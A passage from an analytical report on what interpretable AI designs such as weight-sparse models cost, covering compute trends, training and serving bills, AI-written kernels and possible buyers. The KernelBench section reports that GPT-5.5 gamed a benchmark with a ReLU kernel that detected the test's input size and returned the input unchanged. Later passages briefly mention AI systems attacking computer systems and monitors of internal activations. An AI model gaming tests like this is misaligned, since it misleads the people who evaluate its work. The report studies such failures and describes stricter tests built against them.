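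| Bridges | Selected features of a dense model | No extra serving cost; 100 to 1,000 times the training compute for a full partner | 4 layers | Good for the dense model, poor for its partner |

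## Compute trends: what a penalty means in years and money

The cost penalty for these interpretable designs ranges from almost nothing for an ordinary mixture of experts to the 100 to 1,000 times that Gao and colleagues estimate for weight-sparse models. Because developers' compute grows every year, a penalty can also be expressed as a delay.

### From a penalty to a delay

Suppose the compute available for training grows by a factor g each year. After t years a developer has g^t times as much, and a penalty of P uses up the whole increase when g^t = P. An interpretable model trained on the newest budget therefore matches a dense model trained earlier by

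delay = ln P / ln g years.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. *Trends in AI*, which the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of 2.5 per year, and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49.

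| Cost penalty | Delay in years if g = 5 (frontier training compute) | g = 2.5 (new chip capacity) | g = 1.49 (chip performance per dollar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.5 | 17.3 |

The g = 5 column applies to a lab that spends an entire frontier training budget on the interpretable model. In December 2026, such a lab could match a dense model from between August 2022 (three months before ChatGPT came out) and January 2024.

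It would pay far more for that model than the original developer did. Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, according to Epoch AI, and the cost of training grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost grows 36-fold in 2.9 years and about 216-fold in 4.3 years.

The g = 1.49 column gives the wait if spending stays flat and chips get cheaper. Epoch AI estimates the growth rate at 36 to 66% a year (90% confidence range), so a penalty of 100 could take 9 to 15 years to disappear.

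Even this may be too optimistic for a model that skips zeros on a GPU's general-purpose cores, because Epoch AI's measure uses peak rates, which come from the tensor cores. In its table, the GB200 has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar. The GB200's tensor cores are about 2.5 times as fast, which implies the chip costs about 1.4 times as much. Its general-purpose cores are about 1.3 times as fast, so they do roughly a tenth less arithmetic per dollar than the H100's. If that trend continued, waiting for cheaper GPUs would never make up for the penalty.

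### What the formula leaves out

By the time an interpretable model matches an old dense model, newer dense models will be better, and if the penalty stays constant, the gap in compute never closes. The same delay may also mean a larger gap in capability than it used to. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

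Growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. They can outgrow the industry only by increasing that share, which they cannot do indefinitely. World AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate (g = 3), the delay for weight-sparse models would be 4.2 to 6.3 years. Epoch AI also expects each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute to add about a year to the time needed to build that compute, although individual training runs might keep growing at the old rate for a while.

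Better algorithms can shorten the delay or lengthen it. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year for both kinds of model, effective compute grows by a factor of g × a each year, and the delay is ln P / ln(g × a). With g = 5 and a hypothetical a = 3, the delay falls to between 1.7 and 2.6 years. If the improvements helped only dense models, the delay would start in that same range but lengthen by about five months every year. This is a real risk, since far more researchers work on dense models.

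The penalty estimate comes from very small models. If the larger sparse model that OpenAI released saw its 35 billion training tokens once, training it took about 10²⁰ operations, counting those on zero weights. The largest training run known to Epoch AI took about 5 × 10²⁶, five million times as many. If the penalty grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.1, it would be nearly five times as large at that scale. If it shrank at the same rate, it would be about a fifth as large. Either would change the delay by only about a year at g = 5, so the result is fairly insensitive to errors in P. However, the formula also assumes that a model at that scale would still be readable, which nobody has shown beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

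### Training and serving bills

The OpenAI researchers' stated goal is an interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Repeating that training on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about 220,000 GPU-hours, or about $660,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. A weight-sparse equivalent would cost 100 to 1,000 times as much, or $66 million to $660 million.

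A large laboratory could afford that. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so even the higher figure is about six days' spending. Weight-sparse training would be unaffordable at the frontier. If a dense training run cost $1 billion, the weight-sparse version would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, whereas OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026.

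Each model is trained once, but serving costs recur with every user. From press reports of Anthropic's late-2025 projections, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $2.7 billion on serving models that year and earned $4.5 billion from it. At the same prices, a serving penalty above about 1.7 would have pushed serving costs above revenue. At the penalty of 28 to 50 estimated for a GPU that skips zeros, serving would have cost $76 billion to $135 billion. The rough estimate for a chip like ESE is 0.9 to 2.8, so serving could have cost less or more than the revenue.

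Falling prices help only customers who are content with an old level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, it would take about 1.4 to 2.4 years to offset a 28- to 50-fold serving penalty. But some of the decline comes from hardware and algorithms that may suit dense models better, and the dense model would also get cheaper during that time.

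Serving capacity has also grown faster than the chips' rated compute. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in rated compute, so each unit of rated compute supported about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier. Sparse models would share in such gains only where both kinds of model use the same improvement, such as faster memory.

### AI-written kernels and chip design

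Some of the penalty is due to missing software, which AI systems are making cheaper to write. Much of the evidence on GPU kernels comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which an AI system has to replace an ordinary PyTorch program with a faster kernel.

Its results depend on the baseline. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual baseline runs PyTorch with the tensor cores idle, although a single setting turns them on, so a generated kernel can look fast merely by using them. Some models also exploited the fact that the test inputs were never negative. GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked for the test's input size and returned the input unchanged, and the old test recorded a 374-fold speedup. Zhang and colleagues switched on the baseline's tensor cores and also tested each kernel with the input values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1,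 without changing the input dimensions.

They gave each of seven models a single prompt and kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts. Agents can instead run a kernel, study the result and revise it. *CuTeGen* (2026) and *AdaExplore* (2026) describe two such agents, and *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results for several others, including KernelBlaster. In the table, FlashInfer is a library of expert-written kernels, and a value below 1 means the AI-written kernel was slower.

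| System | Task | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single prompt | KernelBench | PyTorch without tensor cores, old tests | 1.43× |
| GPT-5.5, single prompt | KernelBench | PyTorch with tensor cores, stricter tests | 0.88× |
| CuTeGen | 209 tasks | PyTorch | 1.71× |
| KernelBlaster, H100 | Chains of operations | PyTorch | 2.59× (geometric mean) |
| AdaExplore | Rescaling activations (RMSNorm) | FlashInfer | 1.75× |
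| AdaExplore | Attention with shared keys and values | FlashInfer | 0.15× |
| AdaExplore | Matrix multiplication | cuBLAS | 0.42× |

A few very large speedups raise KernelBlaster's ordinary average to 10.2, so the geometric mean is a better guide. The GPT-5.5 results date from May 2026 and involve no revision, so newer models working as agents should do better.

AdaExplore beat the experts on an operation limited by memory traffic but lost badly at dense matrix multiplication, which engineers have tuned for decades. However, *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) cites CUDA-L2, a 2025 system whose developers report using reinforcement learning to surpass cuBLAS at matrix multiplication.

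This evidence is encouraging but indirect for weight-sparse models, since KernelBench consists mostly of dense operations. Kernels for matrices at 0.1% density have been tuned much less than cuBLAS, so they have more room for improvement. Agents could also do work that researchers have avoided, such as rebuilding OpenAI's training code to use sparse kernels.

When arithmetic is the bottleneck on an H100, even a perfect sparse kernel could recover only the factor of about six that the general-purpose cores lose on scattered data, not the 16.5-fold gap in peak speed, which is built into the chip. With the extrapolated model factors, the serving penalty would fall from 28–50 to about 5–8. Better software would therefore weaken only the software half of Hooker's hardware lottery.

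AI systems have also begun to help design chips. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had found unnecessary bits to remove from a matrix-multiplication circuit, and that Google had adopted the change for a future TPU. The TPU is dense hardware, so cheaper engineering also helps the chips that interpretable designs must compete with. Still, cheaper design should matter most for chips with few customers. AI could plausibly reduce the engineering part of a bill like the $184 million that Liu and colleagues estimate for their first hardwired chips, but not the area and energy that long wires need.

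### Who would pay

AI labs want to understand their models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, titled an essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. But most of the recent demand is for tools that work on the dense models labs already run.

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them down into readable components. It now puts more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text catches less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and the team wants monitors that inspect internal activations directly. The team also has to investigate why models misbehave,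 including cases in which AI systems attacked real computer systems.

Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

Weight-sparse models fit this schedule badly. A monitor has to work on the model that people are using. A readable model as capable as a dense one from three years earlier may not show the behavior investigators need to explain. Bridges between sparse and dense models could help, but Gao and colleagues have tested them only on four-layer models.

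There is money for interpretability. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports talks with Goodfire, which studies why models behave as they do. The talks came after OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, lists Goodfire as one of four outside groups evaluating OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring.

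One line of Goodfire's research would reduce the need for special designs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that ordinary networks are mostly readable already. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activation) had one main function, and only 2 to 4% remained unexplained. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work.

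Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on which jobs count as related. Even if the percentages are right, buyers who need to trace every connection would still have a reason to want sparse weights, though buyers who only need to know what a neuron responds to might not. A neuron may have one main job even if nobody can say what each of its thousands of input weights contributes, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably explain very few individual weights in small dense models.

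The most likely early customer is an AI lab's own safety team. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If research and development took about 60% of the company's compute spending, as in 2025, safety work would use roughly $1.4 billion of compute a year at the third quarter's rate of spending. The weight-sparse equivalent of GPT-3 would cost between 5% and 50% of that. A safety team could pay for one such model, but it would have to give up a lot of work that would produce results sooner.

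A safety team's needs alone would not justify mass-producing a chip, and outside demand is hard to find. Moffett, Sparxity and Cerebras promote their hardware for its speed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public metrics for how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and where compute goes, but none for how readable a model is. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output, which is much less than requiring readable weights. If a rule did require readable internals for some use, an interpretable model would no longer have to match the price of a dense one in that market.
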